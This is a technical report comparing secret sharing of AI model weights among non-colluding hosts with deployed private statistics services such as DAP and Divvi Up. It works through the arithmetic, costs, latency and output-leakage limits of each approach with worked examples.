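# Secret-shared model weights compared with private statistics systems: what differs when non-colluding servers hold them

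## What are the two kinds of system, and how far has each been deployed?

Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking pieces, called shares, that reveal the value only when someone combines enough of them. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties each calculate directly with their own shares, and together they learn only the agreed output.

Some statistics services already split data between servers run by separate organisations. For example, a browser maker may want to know how many users ran into a certain error without learning which users did. Each browser splits its answer between two servers, which reveal only the total. Researchers have proposed doing the same with an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run the model. A developer who wants outside companies to host a model could split the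 weights between them, so that none of them has a full copy to steal or leak.

Both kinds of system start from the same arithmetic, so the working statistics services could be evidence that splitting a model would work too. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the two kinds of system have in common.

### One piece of arithmetic, two uses

The simplest form is additive secret sharing. This example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which works like a clock with eleven hours numbered 0 to 10. A browser has to report whether it crashed today, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and its answer is yes. It draws a random number from 0 to 10, gets 7, and sends that to server A. It sends server B the number that brings the sum to 1, which is 5, because 7 + 5 = 12, and 12 is 1 on this clock.

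Server A learns nothing about the answer from the 7 alone, however much computing power it has. If the answer had been no, the browser would have been just as likely to draw a 7, and server B would have received a 4 instead of a 5. *SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024), a protocol for running a neural network across several servers, gives the general rule that a value x is split into the pair (x − r, r) for a random r, and neither number alone reveals anything about x. With more than two servers, all the shares but one are random, the last is chosen so that they add up to x, and recovering x takes every share.

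Now two more browsers report, one that did not crash and one that did:

| | Answer | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Browser 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Browser 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Sum modulo 11 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Each server adds up its own column and passes on only the sum. Whoever receives the 8 and the 5 adds them, gets 13, which is 2 on the clock, and knows that two browsers crashed but not which two. (The modulus has to be larger than any total that could occur. With eleven browsers, eleven crashes would look like none.)

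A model weight must first be converted to a whole number on the clock, because weights are usually fractions and may be negative. To share a weight of −0.4, the developer multiplies it by ten to get −4, which is 7 on the clock if everyone agrees that 6 to 10 stand for −5 to −1. The developer then draws a random number, here 2, for host A and sends the remaining 5 to host B. Adding the two shares gives 7, which stands for −4, and dividing by ten gives −0.4. A real system would use a far larger modulus and repeat this for billions of weights.

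Model weights can be split among servers in the same way as statistics data, but computing on them afterwards is harder. The statistics servers only have to add, while a model's hosts have to multiply the weights by numbers derived from the user's query. Multiplying two shared numbers requires extra random data and messages between the hosts.

The arithmetic does not prevent the two servers from adding their shares together, so both kinds of system rest on the non-collusion assumption, which is that separate organisations run the servers and do not pool what they hold. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) states that no server sees any measurement in the clear as long as at least one of the two follows the protocol honestly. No proof can establish that the organisations will behave this way. According to *Production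 Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026), the operators' separate infrastructure and independent incentives and oversight support the assumption.

### Statistics: a draft standard and a working service

The Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), described in the draft by Geoghegan and colleagues, puts the method in the table above into a form that software makers can use. It involves many clients, which take the measurements; two aggregation servers, called the Leader and the Helper; and a collector, which obtains the total. Each client splits its measurement into two shares and encrypts each one so that only its intended server can read it. The client uploads both shares to the Leader in a single report, and the Leader forwards the Helper's share, which it cannot read or alter.

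The two servers then jointly check that the hidden measurement is valid, for example that a loading time is between 0 and 60 seconds, without either of them seeing it. Each server adds up its shares of the reports that passed, and the collector combines the two sums into a total. The reports included in one total are called a batch. DAP sets a minimum batch size and forbids using a report twice. The same organisation can run both the collector and one of the aggregation servers, in which case users' privacy depends on the other server's operator.

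DAP is not yet a standard. Draft 20, dated 21 October 2026, is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, and it expires on 24 April 2027. According to the IETF's tracker, the working group has reached consensus and is waiting for a write-up, but an issue from the final round of comments requires another revision. The group had aimed to submit the protocol for publication by December 2023.

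People are using it despite the delay. Divvi Up, a service of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), has been in production for more than three years. ISRG runs one of the two aggregation servers, and the customer runs the other. In July 2026 Jones and Geoghegan put the total at over 4.5 billion reports, with peaks above 450 million in a single week. These are the service's own figures, and they count reports rather than people, since one client may send many. The load is very uneven, with peak weeks at about fifteen times the three-year average of roughly 29 million reports a week. Jones and Geoghegan say a single measurement experiment can push the volume far above its usual level.

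Divvi Up's best-known user is Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla does not allow itself to collect anything that could reveal, even indirectly, which websites a person visits. Divvi Up lets it gather measurements that this rule would otherwise prohibit.

Jones and Geoghegan give three reasons why such services took so long to appear. General-purpose MPC was too inefficient for the volume of data, a problem DAP avoided by supporting only a few functions, such as sums, counts and histograms. Earlier systems also needed a cryptographer to design each new configuration. The hardest barrier, they say, was operational, because the operator had to find an independent party willing to run the second server. ISRG fills that role for statistics, but a developer who wanted to split a model would have to find its own equivalent.

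### A model in two halves

*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues) describes Otak, a prototype that answers queries using a model split between two servers. The model's owner splits the weights once and uploads one set of shares to a server at Microsoft Azure and the other to a server at Amazon AWS. Before each query, the two servers prepare fresh random data, which the calculation uses up. Otak makes part of this data inside trusted hardware, which runs code in memory that the machine's operator cannot read.

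The user then splits the input in the same way and sends each server one share. The servers work through the network layer by layer, exchanging messages, until each has a share of the answer. They send these shares to the user, who adds them to get the answer. If the protocol works as intended, neither server has seen the weights, the input or the answer, and the owner has not seen the input.

Otak is secure only against semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. It offers no guarantee if a server deviates from the protocol. Also, in the architecture that Nawaz and colleagues draw, a single service provider runs both servers and hosts them with different cloud companies. This protects against a curious administrator at Azure or Amazon, but it would protect less against the service provider itself if the provider can log in to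 both servers. In this respect, the split is weaker than the one between ISRG and its customers.

### Three arrangements under one name

"Secure inference" is the usual term for running a model by such methods, with the input, the weights or both hidden. Papers on it describe quite different situations, often in similar terms because most promise to protect both data and models. Only one of these situations involves outside hosts who must not learn the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) names three parties that help tell the situations apart: a model owner, a user with data, and a service provider with the machines.

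When the model is public, only the user's query is secret. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol in which a client sends its query to two non-colluding servers. Neither server learns anything about the query, and the client can check the answer even if the servers cheat. With 179 MB of local storage, the client can use Llama 2-70B, which would take up 140 GB on its own machine. Like a split model, the protocol runs a large language model on two servers, but the weights are public. Gupta and colleagues report no server overhead beyond that of running the model normally, but this result doesn't show how much overhead hiding the weights would add.

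In a second group of papers, the model's owner is also the service provider and computes with its own unencrypted weights. *Fission*, a research paper on the website of the company Nillion, describes a similar arrangement as its "most prominent setting". A provider serves clients with a proprietary model without revealing the model to them or learning their data. *ENSI* (2025) is typical of this group. The client encrypts its input with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, and the server runs the model on it without decrypting. This protects the weights from the client, but they are stored whole on the provider's server, where a thief who broke in could find them.

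One variant of these systems splits the weights, though the model's owner still has all of them. Nillion (2024) gives the example of a company with a private model for finding security holes and a customer with private code. The company splits its model into two shares, keeps one and gives the customer the other. The customer cannot run the model alone, so the company has to take part in every query. The company has no reason to collude with the customer against itself, so it takes no risk by assuming they won't collude.

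This report compares Divvi Up with the remaining arrangement, in which the owner, user and hosts are all different parties and the owner gives its weights to the hosts in shares. Nawaz and colleagues call this the "fully-outsourced" setting and contrast it with work in which the service provider can read the parameters. Other papers are less careful about who holds the shares. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026), which describes a system that picks the cheapest adequate model for each query, explains secret sharing with one share going to the user and one to the model provider, but a page later the shares go to two non-colluding servers. The equations are the same, but the owner takes part in the calculation in the first version and relies on two other parties not to collude in the second.

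*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats whether the server gets the model encrypted or in the clear as a side issue. According to its appendix, this depends on whether the owner agrees to share the model with the server, and it affects only speed. That is reasonable in a paper about decoding, but the choice is central for a developer worried about theft. Some systems are mixed. In SECO, the remote servers have only shares of the weights, but a gateway server stores the first few layers itself.

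### Has anyone deployed a split language model?

As of the end of November 2026, no company appears to run a large language model in production on secret-shared weights. A private deployment could exist without any public evidence of it, but the companies most likely to advertise one are selling other products.

The nearest commercial product is Blackthorn, from Arcium, which operates a network of MPC nodes. Arcium's descriptions of it conflict. In June 2026 the company wrote that models "execute over encrypted shares across a cluster of independent nodes", which would be a fully split model. In the November version of its site, the model runs in a protected region of Nvidia GPUs, the weights arrive there encrypted, and the nodes share only the encryption keys. *Arcium Launches Blackthorn*, a report by the trade site Solana Compass on the start of early access on 26 June, also says the model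 runs in the GPU's protected memory.

The later, more detailed description seems more reliable. The difference matters because, if hosts share a key, the whole model is still assembled inside one machine while it runs, and an attacker who defeats that machine's protection gets all of it. In any case, Blackthorn was still in private alpha in November, and the models available through its interface were open-weight, which anybody can download.

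Similarly, Nillion has published research on running language models by MPC, but its *Private LLMs with nilAI* describes a service that runs them in trusted hardware, using Nvidia's confidential computing features, rather than on shares. De Poorter (2026) announced a research preview from the company Belfort that handles encrypted prompts at two tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second, in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*. The preview runs Llama 3.1 8B, another open-weight model, so it protects the prompt, but the weights are not secret.

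There is demand for a product, though none exists. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that customers increasingly insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, which leaves developers with no technical means of enforcing the contract. The company OPAQUE has responded with a specification that gives a host the decryption key only after its hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. This relies on trusted hardware, so an attacker who extracts the signing key from the chip can produce signatures that look the same as genuine ones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also build their design on trusted hardware because, they say, methods such as homomorphic encryption are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere. They do not discuss secret sharing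 by name.

That leaves research systems, and several of these do hide both the weights and the input:

- Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Puma*, may come closest to a modern language model. They ran LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and the paper's subtitle puts the time for secure inference at five minutes.
- Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Mosformer*, use three parties and aim at security even against a malicious one, which may depart from the protocol.
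- Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SPRINT*, distribute the data and the computation across several service providers and add differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data barely changes the probability of any output.

For comparison, Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest current models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

Experiments of this kind also do not necessarily test the system with separate organisations running the servers. Zhang and colleagues simulated their two parties with two servers in the same place, joined by a fast local network, and used models of the BERT family, which are small by current standards. Otak ran across two real cloud companies, but with neural networks for tasks such as image and speech recognition. Zhang and colleagues write that computational overhead has limited practical adoption.

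So the statistics systems have billions of reports behind them, and split language models have laboratory runs. Whether the first record says much about the second depends on several differences between them:

- what the servers compute on the shares, and at what cost
- what the outputs give away
- what a dishonest client or server can do
- how long the servers must keep the secret apart
- whom the split protects, and what the operators would gain by colluding

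## What do the servers have to compute, and what does it cost?

Adding shares takes servers almost no work, but nearly every other operation takes a lot. Statistics services can use addition alone because the clients and the collector do the harder arithmetic, on numbers they can see. Servers that hold a split model have to multiply, compare and rescale numbers that none of them can see.

### Adding up reports

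In the crash-counting example, each server added up its own column, with one addition per report, without contacting the other. Many statistics need nothing more from the servers. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography that DAP uses, and lists means, standard deviations, histograms and linear regression among the functions it can handle. To get a standard deviation, for example, each client can report its measurement and the square of it. The servers add up both, and the collector does the division and takes the square root.

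The servers have to interact only to check that each report is valid. Without a check, one client could distort the total, because a share of the answer 1 looks like a share of 1,000. A hidden answer x is 0 or 1 exactly when x² equals x, but the servers can't square x by working separately. Browser 1's answer was 1, with shares 7 and 5. If each server squares its share, they get 49 and 25, which add up to 74, or 8 on the clock of eleven, instead of 1.

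Prio3, the method that Barnes and colleagues specify for most statistics, avoids this by leaving the multiplication to the client. The client knows x, so it can square it and attach a proof that the result is correct, also split into shares. To check the proof, each server only has to add shares and multiply them by numbers that both servers know, which it can do alone. The servers then exchange one round of short messages to learn whether the report is valid, and they learn nothing else about it. An invalid report has a small chance of passing.

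According to the specification's formulas, the Leader's share of a report for a yes-or-no count is 48 bytes, excluding encryption and identifiers. It consists of six 8-byte numbers, one for the answer and five for the proof. The Helper receives only a short random seed, from which it generates its own six numbers. For the check, each server produces a 32-byte message.

The client writes a loading time in whole seconds from 0 to 60 as six digits, each 0 or 1, worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 29 seconds, so 45 seconds is 16 + 29. The six values add up to 60, so no combination can exceed the limit, and the servers only have to check that each digit is 0 or 1. The Leader's share grows to 176 bytes, or to 640 bytes if the client measures in milliseconds. The message for the check is 24 bytes in both cases.

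DAP needs little computation because it supports only a few simple functions, a restriction Jones and Geoghegan describe as "refusing to be general-purpose". A client takes less than a millisecond to split a measurement, even in a mobile browser, and Divvi Up's server software is a fairly ordinary web service that runs on standard cloud machines.

A developer who wants to split a language model can't narrow the task in this way, because the model determines what the hosts have to compute. In Prio3, the client does the multiplication beforehand. No one can do that here, because the developer knows only the weights and the user knows only the query, so the hosts have to multiply the two.

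### Multiplying two hidden numbers

The cryptographer Donald Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. For each multiplication, the hosts use up a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers a and b and their product c. Each host has only a share of each number. The example below multiplies a weight of 3 by an input of 2, again on the clock of eleven.

| | Value | Host A's share | Host B's share |
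|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Input x | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Random number a | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Random number b | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Product c = a × b | 4 | 10 | 5 |

1. Each host subtracts its share of a from its share of w. Host A gets 8 and host B gets 10. They exchange these results and add them, so both now know that w − a is 7.
2. They do the same with x and b. Host A gets 2, host B gets 1, and both now know that x − b is 3.
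3. Each host takes its share of c, adds 7 times its share of b and adds 3 times its share of a. Host A gets 10 + 14 + 3 = 27, which is 5 on the clock. Host B gets 5 + 56 + 18 = 79, which is 2.
4. Host A alone also adds 7 × 3 = 21, which turns its 5 into 26, or 4 on the clock.

The shares are now 4 and 2, which add up to 6, the correct product. This works because w = a + 7 and x = b + 3, so w × x = ab + 7b + 3a + 21, and the hosts have shares of every term. Both hosts saw the 7, but they learn nothing about the weight from it, because a was equally likely to be any number on the clock.

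Every new multiplication of this kind needs new random data, because using the same a for a second weight would reveal the difference between the two weights to the hosts. If the second weight were 8, they would see a 1 in step 1. Subtracting that from the earlier 7 gives 6, which is the difference between the weights (3 − 8 = −5, or 6 on the clock).

In a neural network, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of weights. The hosts can handle the whole table with one large triple. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, they do a million multiplications per query, but each host sends only 1,000 masked inputs. They exchange the masked weights only once, because the weights don't change between queries and each weight can keep its own mask. Multiplication is therefore no longer the main obstacle. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a paper on two-server inference with GPUs,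 reports that such layers can be made fast and that most of the remaining overhead comes from the operations between them.

### Comparing and rescaling

One of those operations is rescaling. The earlier example stored a weight of −0.4 as −4, ten times its value. If the hosts multiply it by an input of 0.5, stored as 5, they get −20, which is a hundred times the true answer of −0.2. They have to divide by ten after each multiplication, or the numbers will become too large for the clock within a few layers.

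The hosts can't divide a hidden number by each dividing its own share. Suppose the clock has 1,000 hours and the hidden number is 30, with shares 940 and 90. A tenth of each share is 94 and 9, which add up to 103 instead of 3. The error arises because the sum of the original shares went past 1,000 and started again from zero. To correct it, the hosts need to know whether this happened. Neither can tell from its own share, and revealing the answer would leak information about the hidden number, so they have to do a comparison on hidden values.

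Activation functions, which a network applies to the numbers between its layers, also need comparisons. The simplest, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The servers have to do this without knowing which numbers are negative. For example, −4 equals 7 modulo 11, so it can be split into shares 2 and 5, and neither share reveals the sign.

Ma and colleagues solve this with function secret sharing, which splits a function, instead of a number, into two keys. Each host applies its key to the same public number and gets a share of the function's result. (The technique is also used for statistics. Barnes and colleagues specify a second method, Poplar1, in which it lets the servers find the most common answers.) 

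Here is how ReLU works on the −4, which is 7 on the clock:

1. Before the query arrives, the hosts receive shares of a random mask, here 6. They add the mask to the hidden number and reveal the result, which is 13, or 2 on the clock.
2. The mask has moved the negative numbers to the positions 1 to 5, and zero and the positive numbers to 6 to 10 and 0. The keys contain these positions in a form that neither host can read. Applied to the public 2, they give the hosts shares of 0. For a positive number, they would give shares of 1.
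3. The hosts multiply this 0 or 1 by the hidden number, using a Beaver triple. The result is zero if the number was negative and the number itself if it was positive.

Smoother activation functions work the same way, with more ranges and a short formula for each. In the example, the mask pushed the positive range past the end of the clock and split it into two pieces, which doesn't happen with every mask. If the keys were longer only when a range split, their length would reveal something about the mask. FuseFSS therefore always prepares keys for the larger number of pieces. In a test of one activation step, this precaution raised the time from 0.264 to 1.014 milliseconds.

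Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, combines all these operations. The hosts find the largest score, subtract it from all the others, compute an exponential for each, add these up, compute the reciprocal of the sum and multiply each exponential by it. Finding the largest of 128 scores by comparing them in pairs and keeping the larger of each takes seven levels of comparisons, and each level needs the results of the one before. A language model computes softmax in every layer, and the hosts can't start a layer until they have finished the previous one.

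### How long it takes in practice

FuseFSS is a compiler that turns each activation or rescaling step into the same short sequence of operations, where earlier systems needed a hand-written protocol for each. Ma and colleagues compare it with Sigma, a 2024 system they regard as the previous state of the art. They use two servers with one GPU each and assume that both servers follow the protocol. The table shows how long the servers take once a query has arrived and how much random data they use up, for two LLaMA models.

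| Model | Input tokens | Sigma, time | FuseFSS, time | FuseFSS, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 6.1 s | 5.6 s | 69 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 7.7 s | 6.5 s | 90 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16 | 6.5 s | 6.2 s | 83 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 8.5 s | 7.7 s | 109 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 12.5 s | 10.6 s | 160 GB |

These times are much shorter than Puma's five minutes for LLaMA-7B. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware and from moving work into the preparation stage, so the difference doesn't measure progress in the protocols alone. On standard tests with BERT and GPT models, FuseFSS's accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary versions.

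Even so, 8.9 seconds is slow for one pass through the model, which produces only the next token. An unprotected LLaMA-7B does this in a small fraction of a second on a single GPU. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. The later passes could need less computation if the hosts kept intermediate results, as ordinary systems do, but Ma and colleagues do not report times for generating longer text.

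The random data is a bigger problem. For a 64-token input, it comes to about 2.1 GB per token, and the servers can use it only once. The number of separate steps helps explain the amount. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, and in each, the servers apply an activation function to 11,008 numbers per token. For 64 tokens, that makes about 22.5 million activations, each with its own mask and keys, not counting softmax or rescaling.

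Ma and colleagues assume that a "conceptual dealer" generates this data and gives each server its part. Generating the 134 GB took about 5 seconds, but sending it over a link of 1 GB per second would take more than two minutes. The dealer must also be trustworthy, because it knows all the masks. If it colluded with one server, the two could remove the masks from everything the servers reveal to each other. The model's owner could act as the dealer without putting its own weights at risk, but it would then have to prepare fresh data for every query, and users would have to trust it not to collude with a server to read their inputs. To address this, Otak generates part of the data inside trusted hardware.

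The statistics service Divvi Up receives about 450 million reports in its busiest weeks. If they were all yes-or-no counts, one server would send 14.4 GB of messages to check a week's reports. In FuseFSS, each server sends 0.89 GB to process a single 128-token input with BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters. Sixteen such inputs cause about as much traffic per server as that week of checks.

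### The extra cost of hiding the weights

These measurements don't show how much overhead comes from keeping a model's weights secret, because Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. They designed FuseFSS to keep the user's input secret. They say their method also works with secret-shared weights, but they don't measure the difference in overhead.

If the weight of 3 in the earlier example were public, host A could multiply its share of the input, 4, by 3 to get 12, and host B could multiply its share, 9, by 3 to get 27. On the clock these are 1 and 5, which add up to the correct answer, 6. The hosts would need neither a triple nor a message for this, but they need both when the weight is hidden. Each host also does about twice as much multiplication with hidden weights, since it multiplies the full table of masked weights by its share of the random b, and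 its share of the random table a by the masked input.

Hiding the weights does not double the total work, though. Comparisons, rescaling and softmax operate on numbers that are hidden whether or not the weights are, and these operations took 42% of FuseFSS's time in the BERT-base test. Some of the remaining multiplication also needs triples even when the weights are public, because a language model's attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the user's input.

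The LLaMA results may already include most of the overhead of keeping the weights secret. Between 16 and 64 tokens, the random data for LLaMA-7B grows by about 1.4 GB per token. Extrapolating to zero tokens leaves about 47 GB that does not depend on input length, and the same calculation for LLaMA-3.1-8B leaves about 57 GB. One 8-byte mask per weight would take up roughly 56 GB and 64 GB respectively, so the fixed part is about the size of masks for hidden weights. If it does consist of such masks, the 8.9 seconds already cover a model with secret weights. This is only a guess, because Ma and colleagues do not break down the total.

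Either way, the figures are for servers that follow the protocol, and protection against servers that don't would add to them.

### A trillion parameters in shares

LLaMA-3.1-8B is small by current standards. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, well within the range that Pattern Labs and Anthropic give for the largest current models, is about 130 times as large. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so the model takes up 2.1 TB. If the hosts calculate with 64-bit numbers, each share of a weight also takes 64 bits, and each host needs 8.4 TB. Together, the two hosts store eight times as much data as one ordinary copy.

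The shares are larger than the weights because their number range must also fit the results. A layer adds up thousands of products, and if the sum exceeds that range, it wraps around and the answer is wrong. The hosts can't compress their shares because random data does not compress. They could store 16-bit shares and convert them to the larger size before use, but then they would have to compute for each weight whether the sum of its two shares had wrapped around, which requires the same hidden comparison as rescaling.

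One host could save space with a method the statistics systems already use. In Prio3, the Helper receives a short seed and generates its share from it. The model's owner could likewise send host B a seed to store instead of its full share. But host B would have to regenerate 8.4 TB of numbers whenever it needed them, and host A would still need its full share.

Keeping the shares on disk is cheap, but a host needs them in fast memory to answer quickly. Holding one host's share would take 88 of the 96 GB GPUs used in the FuseFSS tests, compared with 22 for the ordinary model, with no room left for the calculation or the random data. Any share refresh would also have to replace all of these terabytes.

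Many very large models consist of a large number of sub-networks and send each token through only a few to reduce computation. The choice of sub-networks depends on the user's input, so the hosts of a split model must not see it. They would have to run all the sub-networks for every token or use another protocol to select the right ones in secret. FuseFSS does not compile this kind of choice, and Ma and colleagues leave it to separate protocols.

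### How far apart the servers can be

The times above also depend on a very fast connection. In the BERT-base test, each server sent its 0.89 GB in about 0.13 seconds, a rate of nearly 7 GB per second. Ma and colleagues therefore calculate how long the same work would take over two ordinary connections, a local network that carries 1 GB per second with a round trip of half a millisecond, and a wide-area network that carries 400 MB per second with a round trip of 4 milliseconds.

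| Model, 128 tokens | System | Measured | Local network (projected) | Wide area (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sigma | 1.6 s | 4.0 s | 11.1 s |
| BERT-base | FuseFSS | 1.1 s | 3.4 s | 9.9 s |
| BERT-large | Sigma | 4.0 s | 10.2 s | 26.6 s |
| BERT-large | FuseFSS | 3.0 s | 8.5 s | 23.4 s |

Better software helps less as the servers get farther apart. For BERT-base, FuseFSS is 29% faster than Sigma in the direct measurement, 16% faster on the local network and 11% faster on the wide-area network. The wide-area run takes 9.9 seconds, of which the servers calculate for only about 1 second, send data for about 4.5 seconds and wait for messages to arrive for another 4.5 seconds. A faster GPU would not shorten the sending or the waiting.

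The waiting time depends on the number of rounds. The projections imply about 1,116 rounds for one pass through BERT-base, or 93 for each of its twelve layers. The wait is tolerable at 4 milliseconds per round, but that is short for a wide-area connection. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the servers could be at most 400 km apart. Servers on opposite sides of the Atlantic, 6,000 km apart, would need at least 60 milliseconds per round trip, and the waiting alone would take at least 67 seconds. Larger models have more layers and so need more rounds.

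The hosts could serve more users per hour by processing many queries together, because one message can carry numbers from all of them and the queries would share the waiting time. Each user would still wait just as long, and the traffic and random data would grow with every query.

By contrast, the two organisations running statistics servers can be on different continents, because the servers need only one round per report, can check many reports at once, and have no user waiting for the total. In DAP, the Leader can also hand over a job and request the result later, an option that Geoghegan and colleagues added in an earlier draft.

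A split model runs fastest with both machines in the same room, but that would give up much of the separation on which the non-collusion assumption rests. The same people would guard both machines, the building's operator would have access to both, and a single burglary or search warrant could reach both shares.

Cloud companies often have data centres in the same metropolitan area, so two hosts could have different owners, staff and buildings and still be within a few milliseconds of each other. However, they would be under the same government and would probably depend on the same power grid. This compromise may be acceptable if the developer mainly fears theft by an employee of one host, but less so if it fears a state.

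### More than two hosts

A developer might prefer to spread the weights over more organisations, so that stealing them takes more than one dishonest host and one bribed employee elsewhere. Most protocols for neural networks support at most four parties, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*. Their protocol works with larger groups and reduces traffic by packing several hidden numbers into one share. Compared with the best earlier protocol of this type, it cuts total communication by a factor of up to 6.8 and running time by a factor of up to 1.8 over wide-area connections.

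But packing weakens the protection. With eleven hosts and one number per share, up to five hosts can pool their shares without learning anything. If each share contains three numbers, the limit falls to three hosts. In both cases, any six hosts can recover everything, whereas the additive scheme from the crash-counting example would require all eleven. The protocol also assumes that all hosts follow the rules. It was tested on image classifiers such as VGG16, so it is unclear how well it would work with the softmax steps and size of a language model.

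### Hiding only part of the model

One way to reduce this overhead is to hide only the most valuable part of the model, which may be enough because a thief needs the whole model. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) does this for a developer who wants to use cheap but insecure machines. It splits the weights unevenly between a trusted computer and an untrusted one, using a mathematical decomposition to separate each chosen table of weights into two tables that add up to the original. The trusted computer holds a compact table that contains most of the information. The untrusted computer holds the other table, which requires most of the calculation but is supposed to be nearly worthless by itself.

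For every query, both computers multiply the input by their own table, and their results add up to what the original table would have given. The trusted computer adds random noise to its results before sending them, so that the other computer can't infer the hidden weights from them. The protocol later removes the noise exactly, so no accuracy is lost. Refael and colleagues call the protocol efficient if the trusted computer does no more than a small fraction of the work, for example a tenth.

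In this threat model, the attacker has full control of the untrusted computer for as long as it likes, and it knows the model's architecture and the protocol. It can reach the trusted computer only through ordinary queries, and messages always arrive unaltered. The user's input is not secret, because both computers receive it.

The scheme's security depends on two claims. The first is that the messages reveal nothing about the trusted computer's weights, and Refael and colleagues offer a proof of this. The second is that the exposed weights are useless, by which they mean that an attacker who has those weights and can query the model can rebuild the model hardly any better than one who can only query it. They hypothesize that language models can be divided this way and provide experimental evidence. When they fine-tuned the exposed part to repair it, they recovered only a limited amount of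 its original performance, and they recovered less when more of the model was kept on the trusted computer.

Experiments can test the second claim only against methods that people have tried, so they can't show that it holds against every efficient attacker, as the definition requires. A thief who copies the exposed weights can keep them and wait for a better method. Additive shares don't carry this risk, because a single share contains no information about the weights.

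SLIP also needs a computer that the developer trusts completely and that takes part in every query. The developer could reduce its own workload by running that computer itself and renting the rest, but it could not leave outside hosts to run the model on their own.

It could instead combine the two ideas by splitting the valuable weights between two hosts and giving both hosts the rest unprotected. If a tenth of the 1.05 trillion weights needed protection, each host's shares would shrink from 8.4 TB to 0.84 TB, and each host would also store 1.9 TB of ordinary weights. The number of rounds would hardly change, though. Even if the user's input were public, the hosts would still have to keep the numbers between the layers hidden, because anyone who sees the inputs and outputs of a protected layer can solve for its weights. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a single weight, an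 input of 2 and an output of 6 reveal that the weight is 3. So the hosts would still need to do the comparisons, rescaling and softmax steps on hidden numbers, with most of the random data and waiting those steps require.

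## What do the outputs give away?

Secure computation hides the inputs and every intermediate number, but somebody has to receive the result, which can reveal a lot about the inputs. A statistics service releases a few totals over thousands of people, while a model service answers every customer query, and each answer depends on the weights the developer wants to keep secret.

### What a total reveals

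According to Geoghegan and colleagues, an attacker who controls some of the clients, one server and the collector should learn nothing about the other clients beyond their total. But the total can sometimes reveal an individual report. If a batch contains a single report, the total is that report. If the collector already knows 99 of 100 reports, it can subtract them from the total to get the last one.

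Comparing two totals can have the same effect. Suppose the collector learns that two of three browsers crashed. A fourth browser then reports, and the collector asks for the total again. If the total is now three, the collector knows that the fourth browser crashed.

DAP has three rules against this:

- The servers may use each report only once. They store the random ID of every report they have added up and reject repeats.
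- They may release each batch only once, and they refuse any report that arrives for it afterwards.
- They may release a batch only if it has reached the minimum size.

The right minimum depends on the application, so Geoghegan and colleagues do not set one. They only advise operators to refuse tasks whose minimum is clearly too small, such as one report.

These rules don't help if a single total is revealing. If all 100 browsers in a batch have crashed, a total of 100 shows that each one crashed. *Combining Privacy Preserving Telemetry with Differential Privacy* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of a histogram with an option that people rarely choose, where an exact count shows whether anyone chose it.

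### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any output can depend on one record. Take a process M, such as counting crashes and adding a random number, and two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one person's answer can make a result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data. The δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. The guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other record in the batch.

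Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each server add noise from a two-sided geometric distribution to its sum. At ε = 1, the noise has a 46% chance of being 0, a 17% chance each of being +1 or −1, and a 6% chance each of being +2 or −2. The probability falls by a factor of 2.72 with each step away from 0.

Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 browsers crashed and that only one server adds noise. The published total has a 46% chance of being exactly 2,000. If one of those browsers had not crashed, the true count would be 1,999, and the chance of publishing 2,000 would be 17%. The first chance is 2.72 times the second, the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

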